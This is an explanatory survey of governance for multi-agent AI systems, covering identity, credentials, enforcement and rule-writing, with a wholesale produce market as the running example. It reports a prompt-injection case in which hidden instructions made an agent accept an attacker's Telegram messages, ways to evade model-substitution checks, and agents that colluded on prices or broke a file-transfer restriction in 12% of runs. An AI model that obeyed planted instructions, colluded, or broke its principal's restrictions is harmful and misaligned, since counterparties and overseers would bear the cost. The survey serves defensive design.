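# Governing interactions among many AI agents: rules, enforcement, audit and fairness

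## What it means to govern interactions among AI agents

Governing interactions among AI agents means setting rules for how they may deal with one another, enforcing those rules, and determining who is accountable when their interactions cause harm. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent ecosystem is a set of agents that affect one another and have different makers, abilities and goals.

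Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, an agent plans, acts and observes the results in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they prepared for the Australian government. The model plans, and a program around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. To count as a multi-agent system under their framework, agents need only be able to affect what each other does or knows, so two agents that never exchange a message still count if one edits a spreadsheet that the other reads.

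Standard protocols link agents to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects an agent to outside tools, such as a search engine or a database (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, *Contemporary Agent Technology*, 2025). The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets one agent look up what another can do, send it a task and get back the result. Both protocols set the format of messages but not the terms of a deal, so two selling agents could use A2A correctly and still agree on an illegal price.

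In a wholesale market for fruit and vegetables, for example, each retailer could have a buying agent with a budget and a list of what its shops need, and each supplier could have a selling agent with stock and a minimum price. The agents negotiate prices, quantities and delivery dates on a platform that a market operator runs. The retailers and suppliers are the principals. Most are also deploying organisations, meaning they put their agents to work and can configure or withdraw them, though a small grocer might leave that to a software company.

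Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare as of mid-2026. Most agents in use were either staff tools for coding and research, whose output a person or an automatic test can check, or narrow customer-facing agents that read documents and answer queries from a handbook. Where a customer-facing system has several agents, one of them typically passes the whole query to a specialist and drops out, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The main exception is programming, where a lead agent starts several worker agents on parts of a job at once. Consumers are moving faster than companies because they don't need a compliance department's approval to use a personal agent such as OpenClaw. These personal agents have begun to appear as users of companies' services, so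 agents with different principals already interact, mostly without anyone having planned it.

Some systems involve higher stakes or more agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list groups of agents that trade million-dollar assets or recommend actions to military commanders. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite a simulation of 10,000 language-model agents that reproduced polarisation. However, those agents had cooperative goals and followed rules fixed by the designers, neither of which is true of a wholesale market.

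### Why checking each agent is not enough

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, which misses failures that arise when systems interact. Hammond and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. They gave one GPT-3.5 model extra training in American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another extra training in Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. A separate vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

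GPT-3.5 is long out of date and forty runs is a small sample, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the way the pair failed does not depend much on the model. Each driver had learned a convention that worked at home, so inspecting either one alone would not have revealed a fault. The extra training in local rules made them worse together because they had no rule that covered both.

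Interaction can also produce traits that no agent had at the start. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents developed strong collective biases after interacting repeatedly, even though each agent was unbiased on its own. Those agents were nearly identical and chose between two conventions, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a market of competing agents.

Competition can also discourage agents from following rules. Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate this in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* with a parable. A hundred fishing boats leave harbour and hear a radio warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and come home with the catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. The parable is not data, and it applies only if success changes later behaviour. In a commercial market it probably would. A retailer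 whose buying agent honours every reservation may pay more than a rival whose agent overbooks and cancels, and could then switch to an agent that does the same.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by two things: whether the agents' goals agree, and whether cooperation between the agents is desirable at all.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal, as the two drivers did. In the wholesale market, for example, two buying agents for the same retailer might each order the full week's lettuce for the same shops.

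Conflict here means any outcome, hostile or not, where agents with partly different goals miss an alternative that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Retailers' buying agents could do the same with produce. If each reserves lettuce from five suppliers and cancels four orders on Friday, the suppliers throw food away and raise prices to cover the loss, so the retailers all pay more and none of them benefits from the extra reservations.

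Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents or their principals at the expense of others. It does not require sophisticated software. German petrol stations began to adopt automatic pricing widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over the regional wholesale price by 28% in markets with two sellers. This can happen without developers intending it, because a program that learns from profits can learn to charge high prices. Lee and colleagues note that language-model agents have since divided up simulated markets without explicit instructions.

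Better models could plausibly resolve miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect it to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except where there is no time or channel to communicate. They expect less improvement in the other two failures, which come from the agents' goals, so an agent that pursues its goal more skilfully can make the outcome worse. Researchers can measure how much a rule adds over a more capable agent. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) sets out to do this by comparing the gain from a changed rule with the gain from a more capable model, and by testing whether stronger reasoning can replace the rule.

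### What a governing body can do

A rule, called a norm in the older literature, states what agents in a given role must, may or must not do, and what happens if they break it. The governing body may be a market operator, a group of companies or a public authority. Its reach depends on whether one organisation governs all the agents, several share a framework, or no common authority exists. In each case, its basic options are to block an action, penalise it or revise the rules.

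Blocking, which older papers call regimentation, makes a forbidden action impossible. Spanish fish auctions have long worked this way. Noriega (2007), in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, describes the auction hall in Blanes, Catalonia, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer shouts "mine". The shout commits the buyer to pay, and the hall can rely on that commitment because it checks buyers' credit before letting them bid. Software in the wholesale market could similarly refuse a bid above the retailer's credit limit.

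A penalty leaves an agent able to break a rule but imposes a consequence if it does. Penalties suit actions that look innocent at the time. For example, an operator cannot tell which reservations a buying agent will later cancel, so it cannot block them in advance, but it can charge a fee for late cancellation.

Revision is for cases where agents follow the rules and the result is still bad. When Noriega's group turned the fish auction into software, they found that two bidding agents with similar strategies could place the same bid and deadlock the sale. Neither agent had done anything to block or punish, and the auction needed a rule for breaking ties. For platforms where well-resourced users keep winning scarce goods, Lee and colleagues suggest other revisions, such as a cap on what any one agent can take.

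### Governed agents before language models

Researchers were designing rules for robots and trading programs in the 1990s. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a planned Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No single person could plan every robot's movements, and robots that had to negotiate at each encounter would have little time for anything else. The paper proposes a middle way, a "social law" that all the programmers adopt in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on and they don't need to negotiate.

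They then examined how much such laws slow robots down, using a square grid with n rows and n columns. Under their first traffic law, every robot moves constantly along one fixed, snake-like loop that passes through all the squares. The robots never collide, and each reaches any goal in a number of steps proportional to n² at worst. But the law is close to useless in practice, because on a 100 by 100 grid a robot that needs the square just behind it must travel 9,999 steps. Their second law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. It also prevents collisions and lets robots take nearly the shortest route, but it works only for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. Finding a useful law automatically is also hard. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays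 manageable as the problem grows.

This all assumes that the programmers obey the law and can count on each other to do so. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that when every agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational to follow. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* likewise objects that an agent might do better by breaking the law if everyone else obeys it. A selling agent in a wholesale market is in this position.

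In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu propose enforcing rules through controllers instead of relying on agents to obey them. Each agent gets a controller, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the network and passes on only what the law allows. Their example is a database that too many clients might overload. Each client has a budget, each query uses one unit, and the controller blocks queries from a client with no units left. The controller bases its decisions only on the current event and a small record it keeps about its own agent, so the system has no central bottleneck. A regulator keeps the total load within bounds by limiting how many units it hands out, so the controllers don't need to track the total. The paper deals with accidental breaches, such as bugs, and leaves malicious ones to other work. Participation is voluntary, and an agent is bound by the law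 only if it wants to use a service that accepts only messages sent under that law.

Electronic institutions extended this idea from single messages to whole procedures. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, assume that agents may break the rules, since different people write the agents for different ends. The designer draws each activity, such as an auction round, as a diagram of stages with the permitted messages marked between them. Agents communicate only through the AMELI software, which passes on a message only if it fits a move allowed at the current stage. Once all bids and offers are in, for instance, the diagram can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer. The software also records each agent's obligations and removes each one when the agent fulfils it.

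### What language models change

Noriega sets out the assumptions behind an electronic institution. Participants are persistent and identifiable, share a language whose meaning the institution fixes, and can make and fulfil commitments. Only messages inside the institution affect the shared environment. Each of these assumptions is harder to satisfy when the participants are language-model agents.

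Language is the clearest case. Older agents used artificial languages with an agreed vocabulary, which, as *Fetch.ai* (2025) explains, defined terms such as "product", "price" and "customer" for programs from different platforms. Language-model agents can write to each other in English, which makes them far more flexible, but Bădică and colleagues warn that it also brings back the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to remove. If a selling agent writes "we can hold the lettuce until Friday", a filter like AMELI's has to classify that as an offer, a promise or sales talk before it can apply any rule.

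Giving an agent a rule also works differently than it used to. Bădică and colleagues point out that a programmer could add a statement to an older knowledge-based program, and the program would reason from it from then on. A language model can't be updated this way, because a statement in the prompt lasts only for the session, and retraining is expensive and changes much else. A buying agent will therefore probably follow a market rule in its prompt, but this is weaker control than delivering its messages only if they comply with the rule.

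Commitment and identity are also less reliable. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) argues that a language model on its own is not an agent in the older sense, because it has no lasting record of what it holds true, no explicit model of its actions and no strategy for keeping commitments. This is a fair description of a bare model, though the memory and planning modules around today's models supply part of what is missing. Identity may be the harder problem. Reid and colleagues observe that agent identities are transient and that one specification can run as many separate instances. Dismissal does not deter an agent that its owner can restart under a new name, and a single flaw can appear in every copy at once. Finally, an agent with a web browser and an email account can make deals outside the market platform that no controller sees.

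Language models undermine some older designs more than others. Social laws depended on what programmers put inside the agents, and nobody can determine that by inspecting a language model. Controllers and electronic institutions assumed almost nothing about an agent's internals, so the principle of checking actions from outside still applies. The difficulty now is recognising what an action means and making sure that it goes through the checkpoint.

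### Aims that can conflict

People who call for governance of AI agents may want any of several things:

- Safety: the agents' dealings do not cause serious harm to their principals or to anyone else.
- Reliability: the system succeeds consistently over repeated trials, which Reid and colleagues distinguish from being able to succeed at all.
- Accountability: for each agent there is an identifiable party who must answer for what it does.
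- Fairness: gains and losses fall acceptably among the principals, including those with weaker agents.
- Transparency: people with a legitimate interest can find out what the agents did.

A market can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the same two selling agents fix prices every week without error, they are reliable, and a complete log of their messages would make them transparent, but the retailers would still be overpaying.

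Some of the aims also conflict with each other or with usefulness. The snake-like traffic law achieved safety by sacrificing almost all of the robots' efficiency. Reid and colleagues found companies making a milder version of the same tradeoff in 2026. The companies tightly restrict customer-facing agents to keep control, and the agents solve fewer problems as a result. Fairness can reduce output. Lee and colleagues cite long resource-allocation tasks in which language models often favoured efficiency over equality, and an operator who corrects for this with a cap may have to accept a smaller total. Transparency can also do harm. In a prediction market, where participants bet on future events, Lee and colleagues suggest delaying the release of aggregate positions if agents herd towards early signals. Publishing prices in the wholesale market creates a similar problem. If the operator publishes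 every accepted price immediately, a small grocer can see when it is being overcharged, but every selling agent can also see which rival has just cut its price.

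## Establishing whose rules apply and who each agent is

Enforcing a rule on an AI agent requires the authority to set the rule and a way to tell which agent broke it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. An example is a grocery chain that runs its own forecasting, stock and buying agents, which deal only with each other. The chain sets the agents' goals and permissions, reads all their logs, tests them together and can shut any of them down. It trusts an agent because it knows where the agent came from (its provenance). Governance is still singular if an outside vendor runs the model, since Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent.

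Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under common rules. The organisations may agree the rules among themselves, or a mediator may set them, as the operator of the wholesale market does. The rules have a contractual side (obligations, liability, disputes) and a technical side (message formats, shared identities, monitoring). Trust is mediated. For example, a retailer deals with an unfamiliar supplier because the operator has vetted it. But the retailer can no longer inspect the supplier's agent, read its logs or test the whole system alone, and it can't undo a deal by itself once the supplier has shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because an international body set a shared framework.

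In open environments, agents interact without a common authority that could require them to carry an identity, order them to shut down or hold them to a message format. Trust depends on what each side can verify for itself, and is often absent. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. An organisation that wants to deploy an agent there can restrict it to a narrow set of harmless actions, which makes it much less useful. It can also adopt voluntary standards and deal with others who have done the same, but those standards don't bind anyone who ignores them.

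### How a deployment changes tier unnoticed

The tier depends partly on who the agent deals with, and that can change without the deploying organisation doing anything. Suppose the grocery chain's buying agent emails its orders to a supplier's sales clerk. The chain approved the agent on the understanding that it would deal with people. Then the supplier hands the clerk's inbox to a selling agent. The chain's software hasn't changed, but its agent now negotiates with an agent the chain does not govern. The clerk might have phoned to query an order for 4,000 lettuces instead of 400, but the selling agent may just accept it.

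Reid and colleagues warn that companies may misclassify their systems. A customer-service agent built for human callers enters a different tier when a customer sends a personal agent or uses an AI browser. The arrangement is federated if the customer has agreed to terms the company can rely on, and open otherwise. Some large systems would change tiers if the people they deal with started using agents. For example, Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but as of mid-2026 the suppliers' negotiators were still human.

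An attacker can also trick an agent into leaving its tier. Zenity Labs, a security firm, used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection, and the agent then took messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. A list of permitted connections can prevent this, but it doesn't help when a supplier automates its inbox without telling the grocery chain. The chain would also need a contract term requiring notice, and an agent that is safe even if the supplier gives none.

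### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site on which AI agents post, comment and vote, shows what happens when nobody checks identities. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that on 31 January and 1 February 2026 the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Nothing limited the rate of registration, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple loop. The site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. By 5 February the site's own count of agents had passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

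The ratio makes any count of votes or endorsements close to worthless, because nobody can tell how many people are behind it. It does not prove fraud, since one person can have good reasons to run several agents. The ratio also complicates research. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts and found many of the same statistical patterns as in human online communities. That similarity is less surprising if people wrote a substantial share of the posts.

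Weak identities also make it hard to act against attackers. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to slip instructions to agents reading the site, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. Banning that actor achieves little if they can open a new account for free.

Moltbook did have an operator who could act. The operator secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning and deleted a post that Wiz had altered as a test. But the site was still an open environment in practice, because the operator had not established who was taking part.

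### Identifying an agent step by step

The operator of the wholesale market can do better because it decides who may trade. Suppose the grocery chain wants its buying agent to trade there.

The operator first registers the agent's owner and purpose. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a name or wallet address is not enough, and that an identity should link the agent's operator, the address where it receives messages, its model or software version, the payments it can authorise, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Here the operator could check the chain's company registration and bank account, then record a responsible manager and a purpose: buying fresh produce for twelve shops, up to $20,000 a week. Reid and colleagues add that each running copy needs its own identifier, or investigators cannot tell identical agents apart. Shared logins undermine registration,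 because if a software company runs buying agents for thirty small grocers through one account, the operator may not be able to tell whose order went wrong.

The operator then needs to notice if the agent changes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes hashing the list of an agent's tools, including each tool's version, code and permissions, and granting access only while

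hash(current tools) = hash(certified tools).

If the buying agent gets an email tool, which it could use to make deals outside the platform, the hashes differ and the agent loses access until a person approves the change.

This check can miss several kinds of change. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only a public description, so a vendor could change the code undetected. An owner who runs the agent on its own computers might also report the old list of tools, unless the operator can read the list through software it controls. The hash also deliberately leaves out the agent's memories and its users' instructions, which change constantly. A retailer could therefore tell its agent to start overbooking without changing the hash.

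The owner might also swap the model. Zhou suggests rerunning recorded inputs on the declared model and comparing the outputs. If n independent tests all pass, we can be 99% confident that the outputs of the model actually running would fail the comparison on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar inputs, which is about 9% for 50 tests and 2.3% for 200. But this bound is only as useful as the comparison's ability to tell models apart. On Zhou's measure of matching characters, where 1 is identical, repeated runs of the same model scored from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 down to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. For prose, Zhou sets the pass mark at 0.10, yet outputs from different providers' models match at 0.114 on average, so a typical substitute could pass. Zhou adds three other measures of similarity to compensate. I would be sceptical of this check for a buying agent that negotiates in English.

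Once satisfied, the operator issues an agent credential, a signed statement of who the agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. Zhou's version lists the agent, its issuer, its model, its tools, its limits and its expiry date. The agent holds a private key, and others can use the matching public key in the credential to check that a message came from it. Before dealing with the agent, a selling agent's software checks that the chain of signatures leads back to a trusted issuer, that the agent's tools still match the credential, that the action is within its limits and that nobody has revoked the credential. Zhou found that the basic check took about 97 microseconds. The arrangement depends on keeping keys secret. Moltbook's open database held every registered agent's access key, and anyone who copied one could post as that agent.

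Agents that delegate work also need a way to delegate authority. Under Zhou's rule, a sub-agent's limits may never exceed its parent's, and each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed. For example, the buying agent might start a sub-agent that can spend $3,000 on berries but can't create agents of its own. However, the rule limits each sub-agent separately, so ten of them could each use the parent's full allowance. The operator therefore also has to track the total.

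Limiting an agent's credentials doesn't help if it can persuade an agent with broader permissions to act for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, the berry agent can't place an $8,000 order, so it asks the buying agent to place it, and the buying agent treats the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend checking each sensitive action against the principal's current mandate, whichever agent asked for it.

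The last step is revocation, and the main difficulty is timing. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process. In the wholesale market, the operator could avoid this by checking the current limit at the moment of each deal. It should also ensure that shutting down the buying agent shuts down the berry agent, and give every sub-agent an expiry time in case the shutdown signal fails.

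### Who keeps the register

For these steps, the main alternatives to the market operator's own registry are decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials, and public registries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator.

| | Platform registry | Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates an identity | The platform operator | The owner creates the identifier, and issuers sign claims about it | Anyone who pays the transaction fee |
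| Link to a principal | The operator's own checks | An issuer's signature, if others trust the issuer | A wallet address, with no required check of who holds it |
| Who can withdraw it | The operator, immediately | The issuer, but others may learn of it late | No central authority |
| Where it works | One platform | Wherever others accept the issuer | Wherever others consult the ledger |

A platform registry gives the strongest link to a principal and the fastest revocation, but it works only on that platform, so a retailer that trades in five markets has to register five times. Common standards would help, but Reid and colleagues report that South and colleagues, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), consider identity systems vulnerable to vendor lock-in. No institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting these systems.

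With decentralised identifiers, the owner controls the identifier through a cryptographic key instead of depending on a platform for it. Verifiable credentials are signed claims attached to the identifier. For example, a food-safety authority could sign a claim that a supplier holds a licence, and the supplier's selling agent could present it in any market. Reid and colleagues judge these standards mature, but there is no issuer that most people trust. They point to Let's Encrypt, which solved a similar problem for secure websites by issuing free certificates automatically. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a basic website certificate shows who controls a web address but gives little information about who is accountable for what happens there.

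Payment networks may fill part of the gap. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants recognise when an agent, not the cardholder, is making a purchase. Banks already know their cardholders, so they are well placed to vouch for agents that pay by card. They have less reason to vouch for an agent that someone runs at home to negotiate or gather information. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* still listed standardised agent identifiers and model registries among the things to develop.

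Revoking a credential is also slower without a central operator. Reid and colleagues note that nobody stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, so no one can reliably announce that it has been revoked. Current systems instead issue credentials that expire quickly. A thief who steals a key whose credential lasts a day can trade for up to a day. Shorter lifetimes reduce the damage but require constant reissuing, which works poorly for long-running agents.

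ERC-8004 is meant to work without a trusted issuer. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* as a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, with separate registries for identity, customer feedback and independent checks of agents' work. In a later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each identity is a token that links to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can sell or transfer the token. According to the same text, the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

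The registries attracted many registrations but few working agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that declared at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file at all, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Such concentration can have an innocent explanation. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, as a platform registering agents for its users would. The registry for independent checks, which would offer the strongest assurance, was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains. These figures cover only the first few months, so they are better evidence of what open registration attracts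 early on than of what it could become.

### Returning under a new name

Cheap identities let a cheat start again. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep earning from a good record or exploit it once and re-enter under a new identity. Put simply, honesty pays only if

V − V₀ + c > G,

where V is the future profit from the current identity, V₀ is the future profit from a fresh one, c is the direct cost of starting again and G is the one-time gain from cheating.

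Suppose a supplier's selling agent has a record worth $20,000 in future profit. A new account costs $10 to open and would be worth $15,000 (V₀), because buyers soon come to trust it. The supplier then gains from any fraud worth more than $5,010, such as taking payment for a large order and never delivering. If the operator ties each account to a verified company and carries the old record over to any new account, V₀ might fall to $1,000, and the fraud would have to bring in more than $19,010. These numbers are invented and the model is theoretical, but the example shows why a registration fee alone does little to deter fraud and why most of the deterrent comes from lowering V₀.

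An operator can also lower V₀ by having buyers distrust all newcomers, but this penalizes honest new suppliers too. Tying accounts to companies is fairer, though a determined cheat can set up another company. On ERC-8004, a cheat could avoid starting as a newcomer by buying a token that already has a good record.

The same weakness lets one party pose as many, called a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another address and rate them from there. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at under six cents on each of the three blockchains, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups. Hu and Rong (2025), cited by Gatta and colleagues, argue that reputation may need support from proofs, deposits or independent validation. To resist Sybil attacks, Reid and colleagues suggest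 allowing each person only one root credential, from which the credentials of all their agents are derived. They acknowledge that the usual ways of checking this, such as state documents or phone numbers, are hard to scale.

### The privacy objection

A shopper can compare prices at a market without giving a name. If every agent must carry an identifier tied to its principal, platforms and sellers can record everything the principal's agents look at, ask for and buy. In the wholesale market, a supplier that recognises the grocery chain's agent could look up what the chain paid last month and open with a higher price. Zhou notes that showing a full credential to another organisation can also reveal which proprietary tools an agent uses and which version of a model it runs.

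A register of owners is also a target for thieves. The database Wiz found open on Moltbook contained personal details of more than 17,000 owners, including email addresses the site was supposed to keep private. The site exposed its users to the risks of identification but gained almost none of the benefits.

One reply is to ask for identification only where an agent can do real damage. De Rossi and colleagues take this approach to trust in general, matching the level of security to the value at risk, which is low for ordering pizza and high for medical diagnosis. The market could let any agent read public prices anonymously and require a credential only for reservations and purchases.

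Another option is a type of signature, described by Zhou, that lets an agent prove that its credential is valid and meets some condition, such as a high enough permission level, without revealing the other details. Checking such a proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check, but this is still negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write a reply.

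Complete anonymity would bring back the Sybil problem, however, because sellers could not tell fifty retailers from one retailer with fifty agents. A reasonable compromise is to give each principal one fixed pseudonym per market. Suppliers could then recognise a buyer that keeps cancelling, without learning its name or following it to other markets, and the operator would reveal the name only in a dispute. The operator would still hold a list linking pseudonyms to names, which would be a target for theft. A pseudonym also protects large buyers poorly, since a supplier that delivers to the same twelve shops every week will soon work out who the buyer is.

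## Writing rules that software can check

Once a market operator knows which agents are trading and for whom, it can hold them to rules. But software can't apply a rule like "suppliers must set prices independently" until someone specifies which agents it binds, what evidence would show that two prices were not independent, and what should then happen to the agents involved.

### The parts of a rule

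In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published a grammar that breaks such statements into parts. Its extended form has six, which Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, define roughly as follows:

- Attribute: the actor responsible.
- Deontic: how strongly the statement compels or restrains the actor ("must", "may", "must not").
- Aim: the action.
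- Object: whoever or whatever receives the action.
- Condition: the circumstances in which the statement applies.
- Or-else: the consequence of a breach.

Many statements lack some of these parts. "Suppliers quote by noon" has only an attribute, an aim and a condition, so Crawford and Ostrom call it a strategy. Adding "must" makes it a norm. As *Institutional AI* (2026) explains, adding an or-else, such as losing the day's orders, turns the norm into a rule.

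In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) wrote a version of the independence rule for simulated firms that choose how much to produce. The rule obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently. Its condition is that monitoring software detects evidence of collusion in public market data, and its or-else moves the firm from "active" to "warning" status. Read literally, the rule makes independence a duty only after the software has found evidence of collusion. Their system still works because it treats the condition as a trigger for enforcement. But the rule is clearer if it separates when the duty applies from what proves a breach, so the wholesale-market version below has an extra line for evidence.

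| Part | Entry for the wholesale market |
|---|---|
| Attribute | The selling agent of any registered supplier |
| Deontic | Must not |
| Aim | Disclose or ask for |
| Object | A price that a supplier has not yet published |
| Condition | In any contact with another supplier's agent, on or off the platform |
| Or-else | A warning for the first breach, then a fee |
| Evidence | A platform message between two selling agents that names a product and an unpublished price |

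This rule is narrower than the original sentence, because two selling agents that learn to keep their prices high by watching published prices would comply with it. The operator can observe messages, but nobody can observe whether a price was "independent". However, some messages that break the rule leave the operator no evidence. For example, if two suppliers' agents swap prices by email, the operator's software has nothing to check.

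The operator also needs definitions. Frantz and Siddiki distinguish regulative statements, which govern what actors do, from constitutive statements, which establish what things are. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives constitutive statements the form "A counts as B in a context C" and uses them to connect concrete acts to the abstract terms in rules. For example, the market could adopt the statement "a completed offer form counts as a binding offer". A selling agent that writes "we can hold the lettuce until Friday" then does not commit its supplier until it completes the form. This removes the ambiguity, but it leaves a buying agent that relied on the message without the lettuce it expected.

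### Rules on actions, sequences and outcomes

The easiest rules to check concern a single action, such as a ban on bids above the retailer's credit limit. A policy engine is a component outside the agents that checks proposed actions against the rules. This check requires only the bid and the limit, and the engine can refuse the bid before it takes effect.

Other rules concern a sequence of actions, none of which is wrong alone. For example, an operator might forbid a selling agent from quoting a price to a retailer after opening that retailer's credit file. To check this, the policy engine needs the agent's execution path, which is the steps it has taken on the task so far.

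Sometimes the sequence runs through several agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that individually harmless disclosures can together reveal something forbidden. Suppose a haulier's agent tells a supplier which days it delivers to the grocery chain, and a warehouse agent tells the same supplier how much each load weighs. The supplier can then work out the chain's weekly orders. Neither agent's path contains the whole breach, so the policy engine also needs a shared state, a record of facts about all the agents.

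Finally, a rule can concern the outcome for the whole population. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion in this way, by measuring how far two firms had divided two products between them. One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the sellers' squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂²

The sum of the two firms' squared market shares is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. The excess is this sum minus the level expected under competition, divided by that level. If competition would have produced an equal split, a 90/10 split gives an excess of (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64, which the paper classes as strong collusion. A 95/5 split gives 0.81, just over the paper's 0.80 threshold for severe collusion. A second measure captures how far each firm specialises in one product, and a high value on either measure is enough for a high score.

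Such a rule can catch agents that never exchange a message, but it is hard to use outside a simulation. The competitive level depends on costs and demand. The researchers set these in their simulation, but a market operator can only estimate them. The rule could also flag a supplier that sells 95% of the lettuce only because frost destroyed its rival's crop.

It is also unclear whom an outcome rule should bind, since each quote that led to the outcome may have been lawful. One solution is to bind the operator. For example, if one supplier sells more than 90% of a product for four weeks, the operator must stop publishing individual quotes and have a person investigate. The operator can then respond without first proving that anyone colluded.

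### Precise thresholds and open standards

A rule can set a precise threshold, such as "a buying agent must not cancel more than 10% of its weekly reservations", or an open standard, such as "buying agents must deal fairly". Code can check compliance with the threshold, and a retailer knows in advance what its agent may do. But an agent can comply and still cancel 9.9% of its reservations every week, always an hour before delivery. The open standard covers that trick and others nobody has thought of, but the retailer learns what "fairly" means only when someone judges its agent.

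Publishing a number may also change behaviour by itself. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment in which four agents drew on a shared resource under a cap. Agents that knew the cap's value requested different amounts than agents that faced the same cap without knowing its value.

An operator can combine the two approaches. It might treat a cancellation rate below 5% as acceptable and one above 20% as a breach. For rates in between, it would ask whether the retailer had a good reason. Most agents would then get a quick, predictable answer, and the operator would need human judgement only for the middle band.

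### Rules that code interprets and rules that a language model interprets

Bădică and colleagues explain that if rules are formal, a designer could prove that agents following them would never reach certain bad states, such as gridlock. Code also gives the same answer every time, but it can only use the data it receives. A filter that looks for prices in messages between selling agents would miss "let's all stay where we were last week" because it names no price.

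A language model could recognise that message as an attempt to fix prices. But the operator gives up proof and some consistency, because the model may classify two similar messages differently. The sender can also word a message to mislead the model.

If a rule is in the trading agent's prompt, the agent's own model can interpret it. In X's main experiment, a planning agent had a confidential file and could give it to a specialist inside or outside its organisation. The outside specialist always earned it 10 points, while the inside one earned it between 2 and 10. Sending the file outside required approval, and an approved transfer earned 9. Without a rule, agents broke the restriction in 46 of 384 runs (12%). A brief rule in the prompt reduced this to 27 (7%). A detailed one, which explained that converting a file does not lift restrictions on it, reduced it to zero.

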